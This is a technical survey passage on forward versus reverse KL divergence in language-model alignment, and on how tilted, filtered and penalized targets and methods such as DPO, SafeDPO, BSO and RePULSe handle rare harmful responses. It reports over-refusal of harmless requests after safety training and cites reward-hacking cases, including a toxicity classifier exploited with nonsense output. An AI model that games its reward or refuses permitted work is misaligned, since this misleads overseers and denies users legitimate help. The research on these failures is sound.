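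Reverse KL does not always pick a single peak, either. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) used reverse KL to fit one bell curve to a mixture of two. The fitted curve stretched across both peaks and put probability in the valley between them, which textbooks would predict for forward KL. To narrow the fit, the paper multiplies the model's entropy term, which measures how spread out its responses are, by a factor α below 1. In alignment training this also changes the target, raising every probability in π* to the power 1/α before rescaling. The responses that were already most likely become even more likely, whether or not they are exploits.

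### Probability where the target has none

Forward and reverse KL both belong to the f-divergences, a family that also includes compromises between them. Each member has a convex function f with f(1) = 0, which determines the penalty for each ratio between the model's probability and the target's:

D_f(π || π*) = E_π*[f(π(y)/π*(y))] + f'(∞) · π(responses with π* = 0)

The number f'(∞) is the limit of f's slope as the ratio grows. It is the price per unit of probability that the model places where the target has none. Go and colleagues list it as 0 for forward KL, infinite for reverse KL, log 2 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence and 0.5 for total variation. (Jensen–Shannon compares each distribution with the average of the two, and total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences.)

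Even with a limit of zero, forward KL penalizes a model for placing probability outside the target, because that probability has to come from responses inside it. If a model otherwise matches the target but moves 5% of its probability outside, its forward KL is −log 0.95, or 0.051. Forward KL rose by the same amount in the bell-curve example from *Multi-Reward Hacking*. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) write forward KL with f(t) = −log t + t − 1 instead of −log t. The two functions define the same divergence, but theirs has a limit of 1. Under either convention, the penalty for probability outside the target is finite for forward KL and infinite for reverse KL.

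The same function also determines what happens during training. Go and colleagues prove that

∇D_f(π || π*) = E_π[f'(π(y)/π*(y)) ∇ log π(y)]

This has the form of ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, with −f'(π/π*) in place of the reward. The table shows this training signal for two kinds of sampled response, relative to the signal for a response whose probability already matches the target.

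| Divergence | f'(∞) | Cost of moving 5% outside the target | Signal if the model gives a response 100 times too rarely | Signal if 100 times too often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.051 | +99 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | infinite | infinite | +4.6 | −4.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.69 | 0.035 | +3.9 | −0.68 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.05 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Forward KL pushes down responses that the model gives too often, but this signal never goes below −1. The signal that pushes responses up has no limit, so if the target gives an exploit much more probability than the model does, a single sample of that exploit can push the model strongly towards it.

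The tilted target gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce, so it only approaches the extreme that f'(∞) describes. A filtered target, which keeps the reference model's responses that pass a yes-or-no check and removes the rest, reaches that extreme. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that the reverse KL to a filtered target is infinite for every standard language model, because such models give some probability to every string. The forward KL to the same target is finite. A developer who wants to rule out some responses completely can therefore express that goal as a forward KL objective but not as a reverse KL one.

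The discussion above concerns fitting a model to a target. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses f-divergences to penalize departures from the reference model. Like the forward KL penalty, these penalties change the target itself.

### One target, four divergences

Go and colleagues trained models on 13 tasks using f-DPG, a method based on their gradient formula. The tasks included writing with positive sentiment, using a particular word, mentioning women as often as men in biographies, summarizing news without inventing names, and writing Python code that compiles. Most of the models were 117-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 that generated 40 tokens at a time, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because it kept the target the same while changing the divergence.

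In the sentiment task, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the text was positive, and β was 0.1. The target therefore weighted each text by the tenth power of that probability, so a text rated 50% positive got about a thousandth of the weight of one rated 100%. The model trained with reverse KL reached the highest sentiment score and by far the lowest reverse KL, but it did not reduce the other three divergences. Its samples also resembled each other more, with an overlap score of 0.70 against 0.62 to 0.65 for the other models. Training with any of the other three divergences reduced all four, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

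A high score from the reverse KL model could indicate reward hacking. The samples Go and colleagues print from it all score 1.00, and several read like advertisements or product reviews. But the same classifier provided the reward and the score, and no second judge rated the sentiment, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the model wrote better or exploited the classifier.

On the word tasks, forward KL training did worse than every alternative, even when Go and colleagues measured the result by forward KL. The four required words ranged from "amazing", which GPT-2 used in about one text in 1,000, to "Wikileaks", which it used in about one in 125,000. In one comparison of the finished models, 45% of the forward KL model's texts contained the required word, compared with 60% for reverse KL and 66% for Jensen–Shannon.

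They suspect that noisy training signals caused this, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. If the target keeps only texts containing "Wikileaks", the forward KL weight at the start of training is about 125,000 for a text with the word and zero for any other. With 258 texts per batch, only about one batch in 480 would contain such a text, which would then dominate the update. The Jensen–Shannon signal for the same text is only about 11.

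Across the tasks, reverse KL and forward KL were at opposite ends of a trade-off. Reverse KL models met the stated preference more fully than forward KL models but had less variety. Jensen–Shannon was on the frontier in every experiment, meaning no other divergence beat it on both measures. When Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with larger GPT-2 models, up to 1.5 billion parameters, every divergence scored better but their order stayed the same.

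Go and colleagues tested whether this trade-off arises because models are too small to match their targets. They took a GPT-2 that had received extra training on film reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2. The two have the same architecture, so the model could represent the target exactly. The reverse KL model first lost much of its variety, then recovered it and converged to the target. The forward KL model again made slow progress, and its total variation distance from the target even grew.

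Forward KL's poor results therefore cannot come only from a lack of capacity. Larger batches reduced the noise in its signal, but it still did worse than the others. Go and colleagues had also chosen the training settings to suit forward KL, so unfavorable settings are an unlikely explanation. They tested forward KL estimated from the model's own samples, and a method that can get samples closer to the target may not have the same weaknesses.

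### Direct preference optimization as a forward KL fit

Many developers may already be using a forward KL fit without calling it one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, without a separate reward model. It inverts the formula for the tilted target to get the model's implied reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and adjusts the model until the preferred response in each pair has the higher implied reward.

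Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, prove that a generalized form of DPO is a forward KL fit:

1. Draw K responses to a prompt from the reference model.
2. Turn their rewards into probabilities over the K responses, in proportion to exp(r/β). This is a small-sample version of the target.
3. Turn the ratios π/π_ref into probabilities over the same responses. This is a small-sample version of the model.
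4. Minimize the forward KL from the target's version to the model's. As K grows without limit, the gradient becomes that of KL(π* || π).

Their own method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), reverses the direction in the last step and so becomes a reverse KL fit.

The theorem's link to ordinary DPO is looser than "DPO is forward KL" suggests. The theorem assumes unlimited responses per prompt and graded rewards, whereas ordinary DPO uses two responses and a judgment of which is better. With DPO's usual settings, the forward KL also compares the target for β = 1 with a blend of the trained and reference models, although the ideal solution is still π*. Others, including Omura and colleagues, class DPO as a reverse KL method because it derives from an objective with a reverse KL penalty. That penalty determines the target, while Ji and colleagues describe how the model is fitted to it.

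Ji and colleagues object to forward KL because it is "mean-seeking". A model that must cover several peaks but cannot reproduce them may put much of its probability between them, on responses with low probability under the target. The even policy does this with response B. They argue that reverse KL is preferable when people will use the model's samples, since variety is valuable only if the responses are good.

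Their experiments compare the methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue, using models with 2.8 billion parameters. The fairest comparison is between generalized DPO and EXO trained with the same reward model, because these two differ mainly in the direction of the KL divergence. PPO, like EXO, minimizes reverse KL. The table shows how often each method's responses beat those of the reference model, first according to the reward model and then according to GPT-4.

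| Method | Direction | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, GPT-4 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized DPO | forward | 82.7% | 70.0% | 79.9% | 75.5% |
| EXO | reverse | 97.3% | 88.5% | 85.6% | 83.5% |
| PPO | reverse | 93.2% | 77.0% | 75.0% | 66.5% |

EXO beat generalized DPO on both tasks and with both judges, which supports Ji and colleagues' explanation, but PPO's results complicate it. On dialogue, generalized DPO, which uses forward KL, did worse than EXO but better than PPO, although both of those use reverse KL. GPT-4 rated EXO 17 points higher than PPO, so the algorithm mattered at least as much as the direction of the KL divergence.

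A method's win rate being much lower with GPT-4 as judge than with the reward model is a rough sign of reward hacking. On summaries, the drop was 8.8 points for EXO, 12.7 for generalized DPO and 16.2 for PPO, so the two mode-seeking methods, EXO and PPO, had the smallest and largest drops. The order was the same on dialogue. But when summaries were compared with the responses people had preferred in the original data, EXO's win rate dropped by 12.4 points, while generalized DPO's was slightly higher with GPT-4 than with the reward model. These figures do not support a general claim that either direction of KL leads to less reward hacking.

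The result most relevant to the harmful tail is a plot of the probability each trained model gave to 256 sampled continuations of a film-review prompt. DPO gave too much probability to continuations that the reference model rarely produced, while EXO followed the target closely on the common ones. Critics of mass-covering objectives predict this pattern. However, Ji and colleagues made the plot with models trained on preference pairs, to which the theorem doesn't directly apply, and the text was about films, so the tail was not harmful.

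Another of their results fits the mean-seeking account better. When generalized DPO used four responses per prompt instead of two, it achieved more true reward for the same distance from the reference model, but with eight it got worse. EXO showed no such decline. Using more responses should bring generalized DPO closer to an exact forward KL fit, so a weakness of forward KL would show up more clearly.

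Ji and colleagues still found over-optimization of the reward. They add that PPO and EXO depend more than other methods on the reward model's peaks being correct, because they concentrate on those peaks. The three-response example shows why: if C is an exploit, a policy concentrated on C rarely produces anything else.

### Are large models flexible enough?

GX-Chen and colleagues would reply that such arguments rely on an intuition from models as simple as a single bell curve, while large language models belong with the flexible models in their simulation.

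Ji and colleagues had argued the opposite a year earlier, citing a 2021 proof by Lin and colleagues that models that write one token at a time cannot match every tilted distribution. Such a model must choose its first token before the rest of the response is written. To match the target, it has to multiply the reference model's probability for each token by a factor that depends on the average of exp(r/β) over all possible continuations. That average can be very hard to predict even if the reward is easy to compute. For example, suppose the prompt is the product of two large primes and the reward is 1 for naming them. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying, but a model that matches the target at a small β has to factor the number.

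This proves that a model cannot match some targets, but not that the targets of ordinary alignment training are among them. It also suggests that a model may match a target unevenly, which could be harmful under either forward or reverse KL. A model can learn to add flattery or padding with little foresight, while a correct solution to a hard problem requires foresight from the first token. Reverse KL would then favor the exploits because they are easy to copy. Forward KL would keep some probability on everything, including plausible wrong answers close to the solutions that the model cannot find.

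An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues helps separate what a model can represent from what it learns. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2, both of which earned full reward. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single answer. When they added the reward adjustment MARA, many runs gave both answers almost equally often, so the model could represent a distribution with two peaks. Most of the collapsed runs gave only 1, which was already more likely under the reference model and hence under the target. Any run that collapsed to 2 therefore missed its target for some reason other than capacity.

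Models that reason about mathematics and code give stronger evidence that large models miss their targets. Developers often train them with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dymetman cites several studies in which the trained model was right more often on a single attempt but solved fewer problems than the original model when both had many attempts. The tilted target cannot explain this drop, because it multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, which is never below 1. A model that matched the target would solve at least as many problems as the original at any number of attempts. If training included the usual KL penalty, the drop must come from an imperfect fit. Some developers use no penalty, and the reward alone does not favor keeping more than one correct answer.

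Kruszewski and colleagues blame reverse KL for this loss of variety. They trained a language model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with a target filtered to keep only valid proofs. In their method, a setting α varies the objective smoothly from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. Values near 1 gave the most valid proofs on a single attempt, while low values solved the most theorems within 256 attempts. Go and colleagues had found the same trade-off with GPT-2 on less demanding tasks. If the model had matched the target exactly, α would have made no difference.

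Dymetman calls a target that the model cannot match "the typical practical regime" and illustrates the effect of lowering β with an example of five possible outputs, three of which pass a check. The filtered target gives those three 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate policy keeps these proportions but gives 7% of its probability to outputs that fail. Another gives 88% to the third output, 5% to each of the other two that pass, and 2% to failures. The first candidate fits the filtered target much better under forward KL (a divergence of 0.07 against 0.91), but the second fits the tilted target better under reverse KL once β falls below about 0.064.

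If the check is accurate and failures are unsafe, the concentrated policy is better because it fails less than a third as often. But if the third output passes only by exploiting a flaw in the check, the concentrated policy produces that exploit 88% of the time, compared with 33% for the other candidate. When β is small, a reverse KL fit depends mostly on the total probability of passing and very little on how many different outputs contribute to it.

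In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), reverse KL normally makes the student's distribution narrower than the teacher's, but can make it broader when the teacher's distribution is very flat. In the paper's experiments with large language models, reverse KL did not broaden the distribution on average, though the analysis predicts that it should in some contexts.

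How far a model remains from its target matters more than how many parameters it has. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) notes that near the target, forward and reverse KL have the same gradient to a first approximation. Suppose there are two possible responses, and the model gives one of them a probability of 11% where the target gives it 10%. The gradients that reduce this excess are 0.0100 for forward KL and 0.0104 for reverse KL. If the model gives that response 10% and the target gives it only 0.1%, the gradients are 0.10 for forward KL and 0.42 for reverse KL.

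## Which harmful responses stay in the target

A model that matched its target perfectly could still give harmful answers. If the reference model can give a response, tilting never reduces that response's probability to exactly zero, because exp(r(y)/β) is positive for every finite reward. The response may still become so rare that nobody ever sees it.

Developers usually worry about a whole class of harmful responses, such as every wording of the advice to mix bleach and acid. Call this set H. Adding up the target's probabilities over H gives

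π*(H) = π_ref(H) × E_π_ref[exp(r/β) | H] / Z

The first factor is the probability that the reference model gives a response in H. The second is the average of exp(r/β) within H, weighted by how often the reference model gives each response. Z is the same average over all responses. H is rarer under the target than under the reference model if its average is below Z, and more common if it is above Z.

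### How low the score has to be

Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses are in H, every harmless response has reward 0, and every response in H has reward −g. Z is then almost exactly 0.99, and the target gives H a probability of about exp(−g/β)/99. The table shows how large the gap g must be.

| Probability of H under the target | Gap needed at β = 1 | Gap needed at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
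| 1 in a million | 9.2 | 0.92 |
| 1 in a billion | 16.1 | 1.61 |

Each further tenfold reduction takes another 2.3β of reward. At β = 0.1, a reward model that puts harmful responses just two points below harmless ones makes them rarer than one in a billion. (If harmless responses differ in reward, the gap runs from β log Z, a kind of average that leans towards the highest-scoring responses.)

So the target can be very good at removing harm, but only if the reward model gives a low score to everything in H. Suppose it scores 99% of the harmful probability at −10 and the other 1% at 0, the same as a harmless answer. The average score in H is still −9.9. If all of H had scored −10, the target at β = 1 would give a harmful response once in 2.2 million tries. With 1% at 0, it gives one once in about 9,900 tries. Lowering β to 0.1 barely changes that figure, because nearly all the remaining harm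 comes from responses that scored 0. The average score of harmful responses is therefore a poor guide to how much harm remains in the target.

### Harms that score as well as good answers

The reward model gives the bleach answer a low score. But it may score a confident answer that gives the wrong dose of a children's medicine as highly as the correct one, if the human raters had no medical training and liked both equally. The target keeps the reference model's probability ratio between responses with equal rewards, so the harmful answer would stay as likely relative to the correct one as it was in the reference model.

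In the earlier four-response example, the reference model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time and the good answer 60%. If the reward model scored both at 1, their ratio in the target would be 1 to 60 at every β. The harmful answer's probability would rise slightly, to 1.3% at β = 1 and 1.6% at β = 0.25, because the ordinary answer loses probability to both. With its correct score of −1, the harmful answer falls to 0.0005% at β = 0.25.

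This is a failure of the reward, and changing the direction of the KL divergence does not fix it, because fitting in either direction has the same minimum. Replacing the usual penalty with a forward KL penalty does not help either. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that its optimum also keeps the reference model's probability ratio between responses with equal rewards.

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) shows how much a model's harmlessness can depend on the preferences it is trained on. The researchers used DPO to train several models from the same starting model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which labels which response in each pair is more helpful, which is less harmful, and whether each is safe. They then tested the models on 200 unsafe prompts from the XSTest benchmark. The model trained on the helpfulness preferences gave harmless responses to 14.5% of the prompts, and the model trained on the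 harmlessness preferences to 81.5%. The algorithm was the same, so the difference came from the preferences and the target they imply. A third model, trained on the helpfulness preferences without the pairs in which the preferred response was unsafe, reached only 26.5%, so removing the preferences that rewarded harm was not enough to make most responses harmless.

### Removing flagged responses

A developer who can identify harmful responses can exclude them by choosing a filtered target. If b(y) is 1 for a response that passes the check and 0 for one that the check flags, this target is

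π_filter(y) = π_ref(y) b(y) / P

where P is the share of the reference model's responses that pass. Kruszewski and colleagues describe this as the only distribution that always passes the check while staying as close as possible to the reference model, as measured by KL(π || π_ref). That distance is −log P, so removing responses that make up 1% of the reference distribution takes only 0.01 nats.

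If the reward is 1 for responses that pass the filter and 0 for those that fail, the tilted target approaches the filtered one as β approaches zero.

The reverse KL to a filtered target is infinite for standard language models, so Go and colleagues left it out when they trained models on such targets. Forward KL can still be used, but it penalizes rare flagged responses very little. A model that otherwise matches the target but gives a flagged response one time in a million has a forward KL of only a millionth. Kruszewski and colleagues write in their ethics statement that following the check less strictly poses little danger in theorem proving but could be more concerning when developers want a model to follow a policy on behavior.

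Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) argue in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that training alone cannot reach the filtered target. They therefore combine a trained model with rejection sampling, which draws responses from the model until one passes. In their experiments, every output met the constraint and the distribution stayed close to the ideal one. Rejection sampling needs 1/P draws on average, where P is now the trained model's pass rate. If one response in 100 fails, sampling takes only about 1% more draws. But the check must run on every response drawn, and the guarantee covers only the harms the check detects.

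### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

If a filter misses a share m of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, filtering multiplies the odds of a harmful response by m/(1 − f). A filter that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often has m = 1 − f, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The table shows the probability of a harmful response under the filtered target when f = 0.

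| Harmful share under the reference model | Filter misses 10% | Filter misses 1% | Filter misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.010% | 0.0010% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 47% | 8.3% | 0.89% |

If the reference model rarely gives harmful responses to a prompt, a filter that misses 10% of them reduces their share about tenfold. The same filter only reduces the share from 90% to 47% on a prompt where most responses are harmful, because removing the flagged responses raises the probability of every response that passes, including the harmful ones the filter missed. Attackers look for such prompts, so a filter's performance on ordinary conversations can be misleading.

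Even on the easier prompt, reducing the share of harmful responses from 1% to one in a million requires a filter that misses at most about one harmful response in 10,000. Two filters that each miss 10% independently together miss only 1%, but this benefit disappears if both miss the same responses, as it does when averaged reward models share the same errors.

Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, studied this combination more generally, pairing support-preserving alignment with filters that had limited computing power. Support-preserving alignment, such as exponential tilting, changes how likely responses are without making any impossible. Across models, types of filter and query budgets, the estimated rate of harmful outputs fell as filtering used more computation, but it leveled off above zero. The odds formula predicts such a floor if the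 filters miss some harms however much computation they use.

False alarms do little damage if they are spread evenly, but much more if they are concentrated on particular prompts. A filter that wrongly flags 20% of the harmless answers to every prompt leaves the other 80% in their original proportions and raises the odds of a harmful response that the filter missed by a quarter. Now suppose a programmer asks how to kill a process, and the reference model answers 98% of the time and refuses 2%. If the filter never flags refusals but wrongly flags half of the answers, refusals rise only to 3.9%. If it flags 99% of the answers, refusals rise to 67%, and if it flags all of them, the target always refuses.

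### Subtracting a safety penalty

Instead of deleting flagged responses, a developer can subtract a penalty C from their reward. Let s(y) be 1 for a flagged response and 0 for any other. The target becomes

π_C(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − C s(y))/β)

The penalty divides the odds of a flagged response by exp(C/β) and does not change the relative probabilities of the others. As C goes to infinity, π_C approaches the ordinary tilted target with the flagged responses removed and the rest rescaled.

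Kim and colleagues prove this limit in *SafeDPO*, and their proof shows how large C has to be. Suppose all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and the reference model gives safe responses at least a share δ of the time on every prompt. The total probability of unsafe responses is then at most ε if

C ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β log((1 − δ)/δ) + β log((1 − ε)/ε)

The first term covers the worst case, in which harmful responses have the highest reward and safe ones the lowest. The second covers prompts on which the reference model is mostly unsafe, and the third depends on how rare the developer wants harm to be. If rewards span 4 points, δ is 1% and β is 0.1, a penalty of 5.8 reduces unsafe responses to one in a million, and a penalty of 6.5 reduces them to one in a billion. A modest penalty is therefore enough even for harms that the reward model scores highly, if the safety labels identify them.

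Unlike a filter, a finite penalty leaves every response possible, so the reverse KL stays finite. Suppose all responses have the same reward apart from the penalty, and a model still gives flagged responses 1% of the time, as the reference model does. Its reverse KL to the target is 0.09 when the penalty C is 10β and 0.99 when C is 100β. Its forward KL is 0.010 in both cases. Raising the penalty therefore makes a reverse KL fit penalize flagged responses much more, while a forward KL fit hardly changes. The worry about mass-covering objectives is justified here, but the remaining harmful responses come from the fit, since the target contains almost none.

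### Training towards the penalized target

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, aim for the penalized target without training a separate reward model. Suppose people compare two responses, a and b, for helpfulness, and the odds that they prefer a are q. Under the usual model of preferences, q equals exp(r(a) − r(b)), so

π_C(a)/π_C(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) × q^(1/β) × exp(−C(s(a) − s(b))/β)

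The right-hand side contains only the reference model's probabilities, the helpfulness preferences and the safety labels. BSO (Bregman Safety Optimization) trains the model until its ratios match the right-hand side. It measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent line. Different convex functions weight the errors differently, but Nguyen and colleagues prove that they all lead to the penalized target if the model can represent it. One choice of function gives the SafeDPO loss.

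In practice a large C makes the exponentials too large or too small to compute with. Both BSO and SafeDPO therefore build the penalty into the data:

1. If people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, swap them, so that the safe response counts as preferred.
2. If both responses are unsafe, drop the pair.

BSO then trains on the new data with a moderate C. In this data a safe response always beats an unsafe one, so whatever the value of C, the loss keeps falling as the model makes unsafe responses less likely. The ideal solution gives them zero probability. Kim and colleagues prove the corresponding result for SafeDPO, where changing the safety margin does not change the set of optimal policies. In the practical version of BSO, C therefore affects how training proceeds but not its target.

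Nguyen and colleagues tested BSO on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, using about 27,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning and three safety methods, SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and SACPO. On both models, BSO had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness according to automatic scoring models, with a larger advantage on the smaller model. DeepSeek-V4, the second judge for the Llama model, also rated BSO highest on both measures. The main scoring models come from the same project as the training data, so they may miss harms that the labels also missed.

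Nguyen and colleagues also varied C from 5 to 50 on the Qwen model. Small values improved harmlessness only slightly, and C = 30 gave the best balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. From C = 40, helpfulness fell and the extra caution no longer improved harmlessness. They say this supports their theory of the penalized reward, in which C should separate safe from unsafe responses without overwhelming helpfulness. But in the penalized target, a larger C always makes flagged responses rarer and never changes the relative probabilities of safe ones, so the decline in helpfulness must come from training.

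A second setting, λ, controls how strongly BSO emphasizes pairs in which a safe response beat an unsafe one. It cannot change the target either, yet both helpfulness and harmlessness collapsed as λ rose from 0.2 to 1. The weight formula suggests why training is so sensitive. At the start of training, with C = 30 and λ = 0.2, a pair in which the safe response won gets more than 10^15 times the weight of a pair with matching safety labels. The size of each update is capped, but a single such pair can still determine the update's direction for its whole batch. In SafeDPO, such a pair gets at most twice the weight of a pair with matching labels.

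SafeDPO's results also differ from its ideal target, which gives unsafe responses zero probability. On the test prompts, an automatic scoring model rated about 97% of SafeDPO's responses harmless, and GPT-4 rated all of the responses harmless. Human raters gave it a safety score of 94.3% on 100 of the questions. For models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the automatic score stayed between 95.5% and 97.9% with no clear trend by size, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the remaining harm. The labels may have missed some harms, or training may not have removed all the harms the labels identified.

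SafeDPO gave harmless responses to all 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, compared with 84.5% for Safe RLHF, but it also refused more of the 250 harmless prompts, many of which resemble dangerous ones. It refused 12.4% of these at least partly, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the strict exclusion of unsafe responses. However, if the labels are correct, the target excludes no harmless answers to harmless prompts. The extra refusals must therefore come from harmless answers mislabeled as unsafe, or from a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests and also refuses similar-looking ones.

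A separate comparison in *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) supports the view that training is at least partly responsible. Across eight families of open models, both SafeDPO and ordinary DPO made models much safer, but the models refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. Ordinary DPO does not exclude unsafe responses, so strict exclusion cannot be the whole explanation. Training Gemma-2 with either method also sharply lowered the probability of the preferred responses. Both losses depend only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so both probabilities can fall while other responses, such as refusals, become more likely. The paper's own method, Suan, also pulls each response's probability back towards its value under the reference model. Trained on the same preference data, it came close to DPO's safety with fewer refusals of harmless requests.

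## Why training is slow to remove rare harmful responses

SafeDPO's ideal solution gives unsafe responses zero probability, yet the trained models still produced some. An ideal solution describes only where training would end. Before then, training pushes less strongly against a harmful response as that response becomes rarer, whichever divergence the developer chose.

### The gradient on a rare response

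Take a model that chooses from a short list of responses. It has one adjustable number z(y) for each response, called a logit, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(y'))

As z(y) increases, log π(y) rises at the rate 1 − π(y), and the log-probability of every other response falls at the rate π(y). The gradients of the three objectives with respect to z(y) follow from these rates.

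- **Forward KL fit.** KL(π* || π) depends on the model only through the average of −log π over the target. Its gradient is −π*(y)(1 − π(y)) + (1 − π*(y))π(y), which simplifies to π(y) − π*(y).
- **Reward maximization.** The average reward is an average over the model's own responses, and its gradient is π(y)(r(y) − E_π[r]).
- **Reverse KL fit.** KL(π || π*) is also an average over the model's own responses, with log(π/π*) in place of the reward. Its gradient is π(y)(log(π(y)/π*(y)) − KL(π || π*)).

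If a harmful response is far more likely than it is under the target, the forward gradient is close to π(y). Of the other two gradients, one is π(y) times a reward gap and the other is π(y) times a logarithm. All three therefore shrink towards zero as the response becomes rare.

The table shows the size of this push for a model with two possible responses, one harmless and one harmful. The target probability of the harmful response is one in a billion. If β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the harmful response 1% of the time, reaching that target requires a reward gap of 1.61 between the two responses. The last two columns assume exact gradients and a learning rate of 1.

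| Objective | Push at 1% | Push at 1 in 10,000 | Push at 1 in a million | Steps from 1% to 1 in 10,000 | Steps from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL fit | 0.010 | 0.00010 | 0.0000010 | 5,000 | 495,000 |
| Reverse KL fit | 0.16 | 0.0012 | 0.0000069 | 400 | 64,000 |
| Reward maximization | 0.016 | 0.00016 | 0.0000016 | 3,100 | 307,000 |

For every objective, the second hundredfold reduction in a harmful response's probability takes at least about a hundred times as many steps as the first. Standard RLHF minimizes β times the reverse KL, so at β = 0.1 it takes 640,000 steps, compared with 64,000 for the unscaled reverse KL, which looks much faster because of its logarithm. At this β, standard RLHF is slower than plain reward maximization because the penalty pulls the response's probability back towards its value under the reference model.

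Forward and reverse KL differ more when the model gives a response too rarely. If the target often gives a response that the model almost never gives, the forward gradient is about −π*(y), which does not shrink with π(y). An exact forward KL fit can therefore quickly raise the probability of an exploit from near zero, but it has no similar advantage in lowering the probability of a harmful response.

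Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) derived the same two KL updates in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They concluded that reverse KL can move probability faster than forward KL even when the model can match the target. Their theorem assumes that the responses it compares are not too rare. Suppose the target gives one response a probability of 10% and another 0.1%. If the model currently gives each 5%, one step at a learning rate of 1 changes their log-ratio by 0.23 under reverse KL and 0.10 under forward KL. If the model gives each 1%, the reverse KL step changes it by only 0.05, so forward KL is faster.

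### Responses that training never samples

A language model has too many possible responses to compute these gradients exactly, so training estimates them from samples. In reinforcement learning, if a sampled response y' has a reward that exceeds the average by A, the update raises its logit by ηA(1 − π(y')) and lowers every other logit z(y) by ηAπ(y), where η is the learning rate. The decrease is negligible for a rare response that is not in the sample, because π(y) is tiny. The probability ratio between two rare responses that are never sampled therefore stays almost the same, even if one is harmless and the other is dangerous.

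A real network uses the same weights to produce all its responses, rather than a separate logit for each one, so a model that learns not to recommend mixing bleach and acid may also stop recommending other dangerous mixtures that it never sampled. This generalization is probably the main reason safety training works as well as it does, but it isn't guaranteed to extend to unusual wordings or requests.

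*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on the observation that reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only if the model samples it. Otherwise the probability can fall only because other responses become more likely or because the model generalizes from similar ones. In one of the paper's settings, ordinary reinforcement learning sampled 400,000 responses in total. A failure that occurs once in a million responses would be absent from about two thirds of runs of that size.

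Rare harmful responses are also hard to find in testing. *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that people use a released model far more often, and with more varied inputs, than its testers did, so a behavior too rare to appear in testing can still occur after release.

### Training a second model to find bad outputs

The method of Zhao and colleagues, RePULSe, trains a second language model, q, to produce the bad outputs that the main model rarely gives. Each training step has four parts:

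1. Draw responses from the main model π and compute an ordinary reinforcement-learning update.
2. Draw responses from q and weight them so that they approximate the distribution σ(y) ∝ π(y) exp(−κ r(y)).
3. Lower the main model's log-probability of these weighted responses, with a strength α.
4. Train q to match σ more closely, since σ changes whenever π does.

The distribution σ is a reward-tilted distribution that uses the current model as its reference and reverses the sign of the reward. It favors low-scoring responses that the main model might still give.

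In the softmax example, the third step adds a push of α(σ(y) − π(y)) against each response. Suppose the harmful response's probability under π has fallen to one in a million. With κ = 10 and the reward gap of 1.61, its probability under σ is 91%. With α = 0.1, the extra push against it is about 0.09, more than 50,000 times the push from reward maximization. These values of κ and α are within the ranges that Zhao and colleagues found to work best. The calculation assumes that q has already found the harmful response.

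They first trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, to complete the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, and an output counted as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the total probability of a bad output instead of estimating it from samples.

PPO and RLOO reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended much lower, with almost the same average reward. These runs had no KL penalty, so their ideal solution contained no bad outputs, and the ones that remained were due to slow training. (The main model also learned to write "member member", a small case of reward hacking: the classifier rewards text that is not toxic, whether or not it makes sense.)

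**Larger models.** The other experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some of them adversarial, and two pairs of language and reward models.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| β | 0.2 | 2 |
| A response counts as bad if its reward is below | −5 | −7 |
| Test responses per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
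| Runs per method | 10 | 5 |

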